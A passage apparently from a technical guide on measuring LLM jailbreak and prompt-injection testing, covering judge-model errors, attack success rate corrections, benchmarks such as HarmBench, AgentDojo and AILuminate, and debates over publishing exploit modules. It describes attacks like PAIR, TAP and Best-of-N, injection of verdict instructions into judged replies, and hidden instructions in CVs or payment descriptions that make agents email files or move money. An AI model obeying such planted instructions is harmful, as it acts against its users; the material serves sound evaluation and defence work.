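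The boundary between the middle two kinds isn't sharp, since Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier are themselves fine-tuned language models. They are less flexible than a general model, though, because a tester can change a general model's criteria by rewriting a paragraph of instructions but has to retrain a classifier to change its criteria.

A judge model is also exposed to prompt injection, because the reply it assesses can contain an instruction to return a particular verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which this worked. It also cites a study in which a change of tone alone, adding an apology to the start of a reply, shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

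### A comparison of scanners from 2024

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues tested how well the judges built into four tools worked in the second half of 2024, and reported their findings in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024). They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models, using about 5,000 attack prompts, then labelled 1,045 of the results by hand and compared their labels with the tools' verdicts.

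All four tools made substantial errors. The worst was garak, which misclassified up to 37% of results in one category. For one group of attacks on Cohere's Command R, garak reported an attack success rate of 23% with a margin of error of 26 percentage points.

In three reported cases, an automated check misjudged a model's reply. One string match classified a reply as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the model had offered to write unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because it required a colon that the reply had left out. A language model used as a judge identified the harmful half of a reply but marked the attack as failed because the other half contained a refusal.

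Giskard uses one model to write safety requirements and another to judge whether replies meet them. In one case, the first model invented a requirement that the target offer users a way to report problems. The target then refused a request for help with hacking, but the judge marked the reply as a failure because it didn't mention a way to report problems.

Brokman and colleagues found PyRIT's judges the most reliable, but that ranking is doubtful. Several of the error margins they report for PyRIT are 0.2% or less, yet they labelled only a few dozen PyRIT conversations, so a single mistake would be about 2%. Some of those figures may be fractions printed as percentages, with 0.2 meaning 20%. Brokman and colleagues also left out replies with ambiguous outcomes, so the tools probably did worse on the full range of replies. Developers have since released many new versions of garak and PyRIT,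 and the error rates no longer describe either tool.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can estimate the true ASR. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. If both are 90% and the true ASR is 5%, then 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, and the judge marks 45 of them as successes. It also wrongly marks 95 of the 950 failures as successes. The reported ASR is therefore 14%, or 140 successes, of which fewer than a third are real.

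In general, with a true rate p:

reported ASR = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (reported ASR + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, p = (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.80 = 5%.

When real successes are rare, the corrected figure depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If it were 88% instead of 90%, the same reported 14% would imply a true rate of 2.6%, and if it were 92%, the true rate would be 7.3%. The correction can also give a negative number, which suggests that the judge's error rates were different on these replies or that the sample was too small.

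A judge's error rates vary between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems with the same true ASR of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The judge reports an ASR of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes more false alarms on the first and more misses on the second. They cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. A tester therefore can't correct the reported ASR using the judge's overall accuracy alone, and has to label a sample of replies from each target and each kind of attack.

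Retries make a false alarm more likely for each goal. Suppose a model never complies and the judge wrongly flags 10% of its replies as successful attacks. If the mistakes are independent, then after 20 attempts at each goal the judge will have reported a success for about 88% of the goals.

### An audit of judges on adversarial replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four automated judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on replies to real attacks. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and had people rate 6,642 of the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful). When compared with these ratings, the judges' verdicts were on average only slightly better than chance.

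The four judges would have scored much better on an ordinary mixture of replies. People rated only replies that another automated judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT's, had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals, the easy ones to judge. All four judges are also specialised models, so the result may not apply to the largest general ones.

By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. If those counts are right, 78% of the apparent successes were false alarms. The paper gives the percentages the other way round, but it also says that the lowest ratings were the most common, which fits the counts.

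Attacks that make many attempts benefited most from the judge's errors. Best-of-N, for example, can try up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the judge many chances to mistake a harmless reply for a successful attack. Another attack uses the judge's verdicts to guide its search, so it may end up fooling the judge instead of the target.

The researchers correct an ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This correction is simpler than the formula above but leaves out successes the judge missed. In the example with 1,000 attempts, it gives 4.5% instead of 5%. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting it as a success.

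### Re-judging successes in the HackAgent study

Some researchers use a panel of models as a second judge. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) describes automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. Franco heads the Italian lab that develops HackAgent, the open-source tool that ran the attacks. One model scored the replies during each attack to guide the search. A panel of three models (Qwen3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5) then re-judged every apparent success, which counted only if at least two of them agreed that the attack had worked. The panel confirmed 1,620 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 702 of Fable 5.

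Unlike the June report, Franco's later revision includes a count from before the re-judging. It also identifies Qwen3.7 Max as the model that guided the search in the first round, so one of the three judges was checking its own verdicts. The revision adds a newer target, Fable 5.1, and replaces the panel with five models, four of which must agree. The scoring during the attacks flagged 6,840 attempts across the three targets, and the new panel confirmed 3,217 of them, or 47%. Of these, 1,315 were against Opus 4.8, 620 against Fable 5 and 1,282 against Fable 5.1.

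Franco also gives the share of flagged attempts that survived for each attack, so readers can estimate what the ASR would have been without the panel. PAIR and TAP have a model rewrite the request after each refusal, and TAP explores several versions at once. PAP rewrites the request only once, using a persuasion technique.

| Target and attack | Attempts | Flagged (approximate) | Confirmed | ASR before | ASR after |
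|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, PAIR | 4,346 | 2,150 | 333 | 49% | 7.7% |
| Opus 4.8, TAP | 7,826 | 1,230 | 667 | 16% | 8.5% |
| Opus 4.8, PAP | 7,826 | 430 | 235 | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Fable 5, PAIR | 3,766 | 600 | 177 | 16% | 4.7% |
| Fable 5, TAP | 7,826 | 660 | 393 | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| Fable 5, PAP | 7,826 | 60 | 33 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

PAIR would have seemed three times as effective as TAP against Opus 4.8 without the panel, but TAP comes out slightly ahead when the panel is used. PAIR also stops as soon as the first scorer reports a success, so a false positive could have ended some searches before they found a real success.

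The panel's verdicts depend on which models are on it and how many have to agree. One of the original three judges had confirmed 99–100% of the attempts it saw, so an attempt effectively needed only one vote from the other two. On the new panel, Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the flagged attempts, and the other four judges each confirmed between 58% and 67%. For TAP and PAP together, the ASR against Opus 4.8 is 10.4% if one vote is enough and 1.4% if all five judges must agree. Of the three models tested, Opus 4.8 looks like the most vulnerable if one or two votes are enough, but Fable 5.1 does if three or more are required. Fable 5 is the least vulnerable under every rule.

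ASR also depends on which attempts are counted. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. If only answered attempts count, TAP's ASR is about 10% against both models. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent resistance to TAP is a tendency not to answer. This distinction is useful for understanding the model, but it may not matter to an owner who wants to prevent harmful output.

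Franco calculates success rates per attempt, but what counts as an attempt depends on the attack. For TAP, an attempt is a whole search with many messages, while for the fixed transformations that Franco took from h4rm3l, it is a single rewritten request. Franco sent each request in six versions, making 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8. The panel confirmed 80 successes, an attack success rate of 0.17%. The rate per request could be as high as 1%, if each success came from a different request. The published rates therefore exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of attack, but TAP's 8.5% is still far higher, so Franco's conclusion that adaptive attacks work better holds.

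A panel can remove false alarms but can't recover successes that the first scorer missed, because those are never passed to it. Franco therefore calls the rates lower bounds. That is right only if the panel's confirmations are correct, and nobody has checked those by hand on a large scale. Franco read a small sample of unanimous verdicts and found that about a fifth of the replies opened with refusing, defensive or educational language. Most of these went on to supply what the attacker wanted, as the bakery's fourth reply did, so anyone auditing such results has to read each reply to the end.

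### Results that a program can check

None of this is necessary when the tester can define success exactly in advance. String matching is the worst way to judge harmful text, but it is nearly perfect for checking whether a summary contains the planted code HERON-4417. It can still miss a code that the model has encoded or split up, so the tester may want to search for common variations as well.

An agent's actions can be just as easy to check. To test the recruiter's application, a tester could plant an instruction in a CV telling the model to email a file to a test mailbox. The logs would show whether the model requested the email tool and whether the application's code ran it, and the mailbox would show whether the file arrived. If the model requested the email but a permission check blocked it, the attack succeeded against the model but failed against the application. The tester has to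 choose which outcome counts as success, but a program can then check for it. The test mailbox needs an address that no legitimate task would use, or an ordinary email could be mistaken for a successful attack.

Where the evidence is less direct, a fixed rule can limit a model's mistakes. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang et al., 2026) used three small language models to judge whether a coding agent had followed hostile instructions in a skill file, which gives an agent extra abilities. The judges had to base their verdicts on lines from the agent's transcript. If all the lines cited for a success were refusals, such as a statement that the agent did not run a command, a rule overturned the verdict. The rule uses string matching, which is safer here than in a general judge because it checks only the cited lines. A log of the commands that ran would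 be better evidence, since an agent's description of its own actions can be wrong.

Running the code that a model writes can only partly show whether an attack has succeeded. *Breaking the Code* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, assesses separately whether the agent refused, whether its code could cause harm and whether the code runs. A sandbox test can establish whether the code runs, but the study used a language model to decide whether it was malicious.

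The bakery could search every reply for its real quantities because it already has the recipe. Harmful text usually can't be checked this way. To check dangerous instructions, a tester would need a correct set to compare them with, and a public tool could hardly include one.

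## Benchmarks for models and for agents

Even with a reliable judge, an attack success rate (ASR) describes only one test. To compare how well two models resist attacks, evaluators have to run the same test on both, and benchmarks provide that test.

### What a benchmark fixes and a scanner leaves open

The designers of an attack benchmark must choose its goals, attacks, targets, budget and judge. The table lists possible choices for testing the recruiter's application with hostile CVs.

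| What the designers fix | A possible choice | What a different choice would do |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Make the application email another candidate's CV to a test mailbox | An easier goal, such as a flattering summary, would raise the ASR |
| Attacks | 50 CVs with hidden instructions | Less persuasive instructions would lower it |
| Targets | Three named models with the same system prompt and tools | A stricter system prompt might lower it for all three |
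| Budget | One attempt per CV | Ten attempts per CV would raise the ASR per goal |
| Judge | A check of the test mailbox | Counting emails that a permission check blocked would raise it |

Users of a scanner make most of these choices themselves. Two companies can both report that they ran garak on their assistants even if they used different probes, numbers of replies and pass marks. A team could turn garak into a benchmark by publishing one configuration, naming the version of the software and asking everyone to use both unchanged.

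Designers vary the target to compare models and vary the attacks to compare attacks. Fang and colleagues, for example, let each attack keep its own budget, so their results are better for comparing two models under one attack than for comparing two attacks on one model.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Before 2024, researchers who invented a jailbreak often chose their own forbidden requests and their own judge, so their published success rates were hard to compare. HarmBench, released in February 2024, provided a shared list of harmful behaviours, a test harness, and a trained classifier to judge whether an attack had succeeded. HarmBench tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Researchers could add a new attack to the harness and compare it with the existing ones without rewriting them.

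JailbreakBench followed soon afterwards with 100 forbidden goals. It also has 100 harmless goals on similar topics, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The benchmark stores attack artifacts, which are the exact prompts an attack produced for a particular target. Other researchers can resend these prompts without repeating the search for them, which can take a long time, or check whether a new judge agrees with the old verdicts. The artifacts don't replace the attack's code, because a defence that blocks the stored prompts may not stop the code from finding new ones.

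Cisco (2026) lists HarmBench among the widely used safety benchmarks, and other researchers reuse parts of it. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people try to elicit 240 of its harmful behaviours, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* included its classifier among the judges it audited. The list of behaviours has probably stayed more useful than the attacks, because a developer who has blocked one way of asking for malware still wants the model to refuse the request when it is phrased differently.

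### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared benchmarks for AI. The benchmark is designed to measure how much worse a model behaves under attack than in ordinary use. Version 0.5 is a draft meant mainly to test the method.

The harness first sends the target 1,200 undisguised hazardous requests from AILuminate, an earlier MLCommons safety benchmark. The requests cover 12 categories, including violent crime, privacy and hate. A judge model marks whether each reply violates the safety standard, and the safe rate is the share of replies that don't. The harness then rewrites every request with each of the benchmark's attack methods and sends the rewritten requests, and the same judge marks the replies.

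Resilience Gap = safe rate on the plain requests − safe rate on the rewritten requests

Under attack, the average safe rate of 39 text models fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a drop of 19.8 percentage points, and every model did worse. Goel and colleagues also give each model one of five grades, mostly by comparing its rate of unsafe replies with that of a reference model. Under attack, 35 of the 39 received a lower grade. The safe rate of five models that accept images as well as text fell by an average of 25.3 points, but that test used only two attack methods, and one of the five scored better under attack.

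A small gap between a model's safe rates with and without attacks isn't necessarily good. Suppose attacks reduce model A's safe rate from 95% to 75%, and model B's from 50% to 45%. B's gap is 5 points and A's is 20, but B gives more unsafe replies in both conditions. A model that complied with every request would have no gap. A low initial safe rate may also explain why the gap was only 6.4 points for requests for sexual content, which had the lowest safe rate of any category before the attacks. Readers therefore need both safe rates as well as the gap, and Goel and colleagues report all three.

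The gap also depends on which attacks the designers include, because each attack counts equally. The two most effective methods had a large effect on the overall score, and the least effective had almost none. Adding more weak methods would therefore make every model look more resilient, although a real attacker would use the strong ones. Goel and colleagues say the score is not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

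The judge's mistakes cast more doubt on the results. When Goel and colleagues tested it on replies to attacks, it missed 17.1% of the violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the harmless replies. At those error rates, it should flag at least 29.7% of any model's replies, even if all of them were harmless, but it flagged only 20.1% of the replies to plain requests. Perhaps it wrongly flags fewer replies to plain requests, or the test examples were unusually hard.

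If the judge does raise fewer false alarms on plain requests, its errors explain part of the gap. Correcting the attack result with the measured error rates lowers the share of unsafe replies from 40% to about 19%. The real gap could then be anywhere from zero to about 19 points, depending on how many of the 20.1% were real violations. If the test examples were unusually hard, the judge's error rates on the benchmark itself are unknown.

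Version 0.5 doesn't help anyone choose a model either, because MLCommons tested only open-weight models and published the results without naming the models. The engineers picked from the 100 highest-ranked open models on a public leaderboard and skipped any that failed to run, so the averages may not represent open models in general.

### What MLCommons has released since

The consortium planned to release version 1.0 with public leaderboards in the first quarter of 2026, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. In February it instead released version 0.7, which MLCommons (2026) describes as "not a Benchmark release". *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that publishing comparative scores could have misled people, because nobody had measured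 the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack. In June 2026 MLCommons still listed version 0.5, as a draft.

Version 0.7 consists of a classification of jailbreaks that fit in a single message, together with a method for building a benchmark from it. The classification has four main families:

- changes of wording that keep the meaning of the request
- unusual encodings and formats
- open attempts to override the rules or to reframe the request, for example as role play
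- requests assembled from several parts or in a particular order

Each prompt goes into exactly one category, according to the main way it manipulates the model. Labellers may still disagree about a prompt that combines role play with an encoding.

Maple and colleagues want these categories because a model's score can rise without the model getting better. If the designers of a new release of the benchmark include fewer encoded requests, a model that handles them badly will score higher. Reporting results separately for each attack family would reveal this and show the developer what to work on. They also want the next full benchmark to generate its attacks with audited code, sample them from the whole classification, and measure the judge's errors for each family. Version 0.7 does not cover conversations, languages other than English or indirect prompt injection.

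### How conversations and costs change the rankings

Testing models only with single messages, and not with conversations, can change which ones look safest. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco compared 15 commercial models, testing each with single messages and with conversations that adapted to its refusals.

| Model | ASR with single messages | ASR in conversations |
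|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Anthropic's Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| Amazon's Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

Nova 2 Lite had the lowest ASR in conversations, but a buyer who looked only at the single-message results might have rejected it. For more than half of the models, the single-message and conversation ASRs differed by at least 15 percentage points. Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off had the highest ASR in conversations, at 88%, and turning the mode on cut that rate roughly in half. Benchmarks therefore have to specify a model's settings as well as its name.

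The exact order is less certain. Cisco used a little over 1,400 conversations, or fewer than 100 per model, so the difference between 8% and 11% could easily be chance, though a gap as large as Gemini 3 Pro's is hard to explain that way. Cisco also sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits if buyers distrust the usual benchmarks.

Cisco also cites research in which many safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with a model's general capability than with safety. If so, a new model can rank higher on such a benchmark mainly because it is more capable, even if its safeguards haven't changed.

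FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, ranks models by what an attack costs. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four models to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It counts only universal jailbreaks, which it defines as those that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area. FAR.AI combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model, 1,000 of them at random and 500 with guidance from experts. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), its press release, gives these results:

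| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The press release says that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once", but this is true only of universal jailbreaks. Franco had already reported hundreds of jailbreaks of Fable 5, though each had to work on only one request. Franco's result is more relevant to someone who wants one particular answer, while FAR.AI's is more relevant to someone who wants a technique to reuse or sell.

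Cost is a useful measure because it accounts for the attacker's budget, which an ASR alone doesn't. But the cost can fall without any change to the model, for example if somebody publishes a better technique. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound for FAR.AI's search method, so another method might find a universal jailbreak for less.

### How AgentDojo tests agents

All of these benchmarks evaluate the text of a model's replies. Agents can also send emails or transfer money, so a benchmark for agents needs an environment where they can do these things without causing harm. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced four simulated environments for testing prompt injection: an office workspace with email, a calendar and file storage; a bank; a travel booking service; and the messaging service Slack.

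Each environment gives the agent tools, such as a function that makes a payment, and keeps a record of its current state, such as the balance of every account. A user task is something the user legitimately wants, and an injection task is something the attacker wants. A test combines one of each. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise recent transactions, and the attacker wants it to send money to another account. The test would go like this:

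1. The software sets up the simulated bank and puts the attacker's text somewhere outside text would normally appear, such as the description of a payment.
2. The agent receives the user's request and starts to use its tools. When it reads the transactions, it also reads the attacker's text.
3. When the agent has finished, one function checks whether it completed the user's task, and another checks the state of the bank to see whether the money moved.

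The two checks are independent, so a test can end in four ways.

| | Attacker's goal achieved | Attacker's goal not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **User's task completed** | The agent served both, and the user may notice nothing | The agent worked as intended |
| **User's task not completed** | The attacker diverted the agent | The agent did no harm but was no help |

Researchers can then report the agent's usefulness and the attacker's success rate separately. They also run the user tasks without any attack to see how well the agent works normally. A defence that blocked every payment would stop the attacker, but it would also make the agent less useful because the agent could no longer pay the user's bills.

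AgentDojo avoids most of the problems with judge models because a program checks the state of the environment. However, this works only for attacks that change the state. If a hidden instruction makes an agent write a misleading summary, checking the bank or the mailbox won't reveal the attack, because the agent hasn't sent any money or email.

An agent can also seem secure because it isn't competent enough to do what the attacker wants. To detect this, AgentDojo gives the agent the injection tasks as if they were ordinary user requests, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Suppose an agent completes 40% of the attacker's tasks when its own user asks for them, and 20% when the instructions are hidden in a document. The ASR of 20% looks fairly low, but the agent may have obeyed about half of the injected instructions it was able to carry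 out. If the developer switches to a more capable model that is just as easily fooled, the ASR will rise.

The benchmark pairs every user task in an environment with every injection task. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks for the banking environment, which makes 144 pairs. The results aren't independent, because if an agent always refuses one of the nine injection tasks, the attack fails in all 16 pairs that include it. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore less precise than it would be with 144 independent tests.

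Multiplying the tasks also lets the benchmark grow quickly. One new injection task for the bank would add 16 tests. The 2025 paper counts 629 tests across the four environments, while the 2026 paper counts over 900, so anyone who publishes an AgentDojo score should say which version they used.

By 2025 AgentDojo had become a standard framework for research on prompt injection. Researchers can add their own attacks and keep its tasks, tools and checks, so the benchmark can stay useful after its original attacks are outdated. AgentDojo measures whether text from outside sources can make an agent act against its user, whereas the rankings by Cisco and FAR.AI measure whether a user can get a model to do something forbidden. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so the rankings are not a substitute for AgentDojo.

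### The argument against benchmarks

Derczynski and colleagues argue in the garak paper that benchmarks are "not a productive evaluation of a system's security". Derczynski later contributed to both MLCommons jailbreak papers, so he presumably thinks benchmarks have some use. Their argument is strongest against treating a good score as proof that a system is secure.

Derczynski and colleagues argue that reducing security to success rates misses the purpose of red teaming, which is to find problems nobody expected. They claim that vulnerabilities in language models are an open class, meaning that nobody can list them all, even for one model. But the designers of a benchmark have to know which failures they are looking for and which attacks might cause them.

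A benchmark can be useful without covering everything. FAR.AI published a minimal standard with its ranking and says that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but that attackers can use publicly documented techniques to break a model that fails it. A buyer can therefore reasonably reject a model for failing.

Benchmarks are also better than open-ended red teaming for comparing two versions of one system. Suppose a developer sends the same 500 attacks to the old and new versions of a model, and 40 succeed against each. The totals are the same, but 15 of the 40 attacks that succeed against the new version may have failed against the old one. The developer can examine those 15 and try to identify the change that let them through. Goel and colleagues propose a similar method, which counts the replies that go from safe to unsafe, and from unsafe to safe, when an attack is applied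 to a request. Because a model's replies vary, the developer should repeat each attack several times before concluding that something has broken.

Derczynski and colleagues also assume that failure depends on context, so they see little meaning in ranking outputs as more or less harmful. This is a serious objection to a single ranking for all purposes. It matters less for FAR.AI's ranking, because almost no owner wants a model to help with chemical weapons.

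Designers can also build some of the context into the test. In AgentDojo, the user's request shows which actions are unauthorised. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a benchmark of more than 1,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one. It reports separate scores for risk and unnecessary refusals, so a hospital and a children's publisher can weigh them differently. A company can go further and write a benchmark for its own application and policy. Nobody else could use the scores, but the company could rerun the tests whenever it changed the model or system prompt.

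Derczynski and colleagues also point out that fixed prompts become outdated. Developers learn to block the prompts in a well-known set, and the prompts may get into a model's training data because they are on the web. Scores keep rising while the part of the set that still resembles real attacks shrinks. The same thing happened with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers used for so long that they fitted their methods to it. An attack set may become outdated faster, because attackers and defenders each deliberately try to get around what the other has done.

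A benchmark's age matters less when a developer is looking for regressions, because an old attack that starts to work again is a problem even if it is well known. But an old set may be almost useless for choosing between current models. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking based on a fixed set of 1,000 prompts, has been marked as deprecated since January 2025.

### Renewing the attacks

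The simplest remedy is to keep some of the prompts private. Scale AI has released 500 of its harmful prompts but also uses a private set, so that developers can't train on everything in the test. AILuminate also has a hidden set, but version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark took its requests from the public set. Private prompts are also hard to keep secret, because testing a hosted model means sending them to the company that runs it.

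MLCommons plans to keep adding new attacks. Maple and colleagues mostly select attacks from a systematic review of the literature, but one that suddenly becomes prominent can qualify sooner if the reputable press covers it heavily, practitioners quickly take it up, or an outside body wants to include it in a benchmark or standard. They also intend to review the classification periodically. FAR.AI's method of combining known techniques at random can also produce attacks that a model hasn't seen, though a developer could still prepare for the individual techniques.

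Changing the attacks makes it harder to track progress. If a model's ASR was 30% on last year's set and a new version's is 20% on this year's, the model may have improved or the new attacks may be weaker. Running both sets on an unchanged open-weight model can help show which. If its ASR also falls from 30% to 20%, the new attacks are probably weaker. The comparison is only approximate, since attacks that are weaker against one model may not be weaker against another. MLCommons' reference model would suit this test because it has open weights and is small enough for other people to run. A developer could use a fixed set to look for regressions and a renewed one to estimate how well the model resists current attacks.

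Even a new set of attacks is fixed once the test begins, and defences that stop almost every attack in a fixed set can fail against attackers who adapt. Li and colleagues found that human testers exceeded a 70% ASR on HarmBench against defences with reported rates below 10%. A high ASR on a benchmark is therefore good evidence that a system is weak, while a low one shows only that those attacks failed with that budget. Before relying on a low score, readers should check how old the attacks are, whether the developer could have trained on them, and whether the attacker could read the replies and try again.

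## Whether to publish working attack modules

Publishing a benchmark's prompts lets other researchers check the scores, but it also gives everyone a set of attacks that have worked. Attack modules have the same drawback, since the command that tests a system can also attack it. People in conventional security have long argued about this, and researchers have measured some of the consequences.

### The case for publication

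Supporters of publication usually argue along these lines:

1. Defenders need tests they can run, because a written description doesn't tell them whether their own system is vulnerable.
2. Attackers often have the technique already, so publishing it gives them little.
3. Publicity makes suppliers fix flaws and makes owners install the fixes.

If all of these claims are true, publication helps defenders more than attackers. Evidence from conventional software supports some of them better than others.

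### How often defenders lack a test

*Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found public reports showing how to trigger the flaw for only 21.1% of CVEs. Many exploit links in the main US vulnerability database led to unmaintained websites. For most flaws, an organisation that can't write its own exploit has to judge whether it is vulnerable from version numbers, which are sometimes misleading. A maintained library like Metasploit therefore gives defenders working exploits that they often lack.

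Defenders also use exploits to learn what an attack looks like. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes Encore, a program that turns public exploits into rules for finding attacks in a system's logs. Of the 45 CVEs in its evaluation, 37 already had a published rule. For 33 of those, exploit code had been public for a median of 22 days before the first rule came out. Encore could have produced a rule in that time, but attackers could also have used the exploit code while there was no published rule to detect them.

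### How many attackers already have the technique

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites research by Charrier and Weiner on 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023. Of these, 97 were zero-days, meaning that attackers were already exploiting them when they became public. Keeping an exploit secret would not have stopped the attackers who already had one. But the sample includes only exploited flaws, and most flaws have no recorded attacks.

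The same paper cites a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 zero-days, based on data from 11 million machines. Attackers had used these flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 afterwards. A few attackers had the technique beforehand, and many more seem to have acquired it once the flaw was public.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, found 665 Metasploit modules for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. About a third came out after the evidence of exploitation, so they can't have started the attacks. The other 443 were available by then. Some of them may have helped attackers, but attacks often begin before anyone records them.

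### What happened when Metasploit modules came out

In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) looked for traces of Metasploit in almost four years of data from honeypots (decoy machines that record attacks) at about 50 sites in 30 countries. They ran Metasploit's modules against an identical decoy in a laboratory, noted the traffic pattern each one produced, and then searched the honeypot data for the same patterns.

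About 19,000 groups of recorded attacks matched. Many of these probably came from other tools that attack the same services, so Ramirez-Silva and Dacier first kept only the groups whose busiest day fell within five days of the module's release. That left about 700. Attacks in these groups peaked the day after release and mostly stopped a day or two later. Some began before the release.

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier concluded that organised groups watch for new modules and immediately try them across the internet. They had expected amateurs, whose attacks would build up slowly as news of a module spread.

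The study's filter guarantees a peak near the release date, but coincidence alone is unlikely to explain why 700 groups passed it. If the busiest days were spread evenly over four years, an 11-day window would include only about 140 of the 19,000 groups. However, a module often comes out soon after someone publishes the flaw or another exploit for it, and attackers using that other exploit could produce the same traffic. The study is therefore good evidence that some attackers react within days, but weaker evidence that they are reacting to the module.

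### Whether exploit code leads to more attacks

The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* has much more data, covering almost 60,000 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020. It combines scan results from nearly 500 organisations with attacks detected by security devices. Exploit code was public for 6.5% of the CVEs, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers exploited 20% of the CVEs with public code (1.3 ÷ 6.5) but only about 2.6% of the rest.

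Among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, spread over six times as many organisations. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks happened 98 days earlier on average than when it came out afterwards.

Cyentia claims to have ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days, but it tested only whether early code leads to earlier fixes and whether it leads to earlier detection of attacks. Exploit writers and attackers may choose the same flaws. A flaw that gives control of a popular product would attract both, even if the attackers never used the published code. Code may also come out before a patch because attacks have already begun and somebody has captured the exploit.

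The type of flaw doesn't seem to explain the difference in activity, because the gap grew to nearly 30 times when Cyentia looked only at flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. Kenna, a security company that sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the research and supplied much of the data.

Comparing attacks before and after exploit code is released avoids some of these problems. In Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1*, detections rose fivefold after the release. But Householder and colleagues found in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* that, for flaws that get a public exploit, the median delay after announcement is only two days. The effect of the code is therefore hard to separate from the effect of announcing the flaw.

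Public exploit code doesn't always lead to attacks. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) found that a flaw's presence in Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, was not a reliable sign that attackers were exploiting it. Similarly, in Cyentia's data, 80% of the flaws with public exploit code had no recorded exploitation. Publishing an exploit probably increases the risk of attack, but nobody has measured by how much.

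### Whether publicity brings faster fixes

Cyentia found no sign that early exploit code made organisations fix flaws sooner. Organisations took 63 days on average to fix a flaw when the exploit came before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. Detection signatures also took longer to appear when the exploit came first, perhaps because early release disrupts coordination between researchers and suppliers. Publicity may also have little room to speed up the release of patches, because over 80% of the exploited flaws studied in Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* already had a patch when their CVE records were published.

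Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra reached a more favourable conclusion about publicity. Their 2015 paper, which they describe in a post for LSE Business Review, used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that the discoverer announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately. Attacks on the publicly announced flaws started sooner and spread further but ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Ransbotham and Mitra infer that publicity speeds up countermeasures, because attackers give up on attacks that no longer work.

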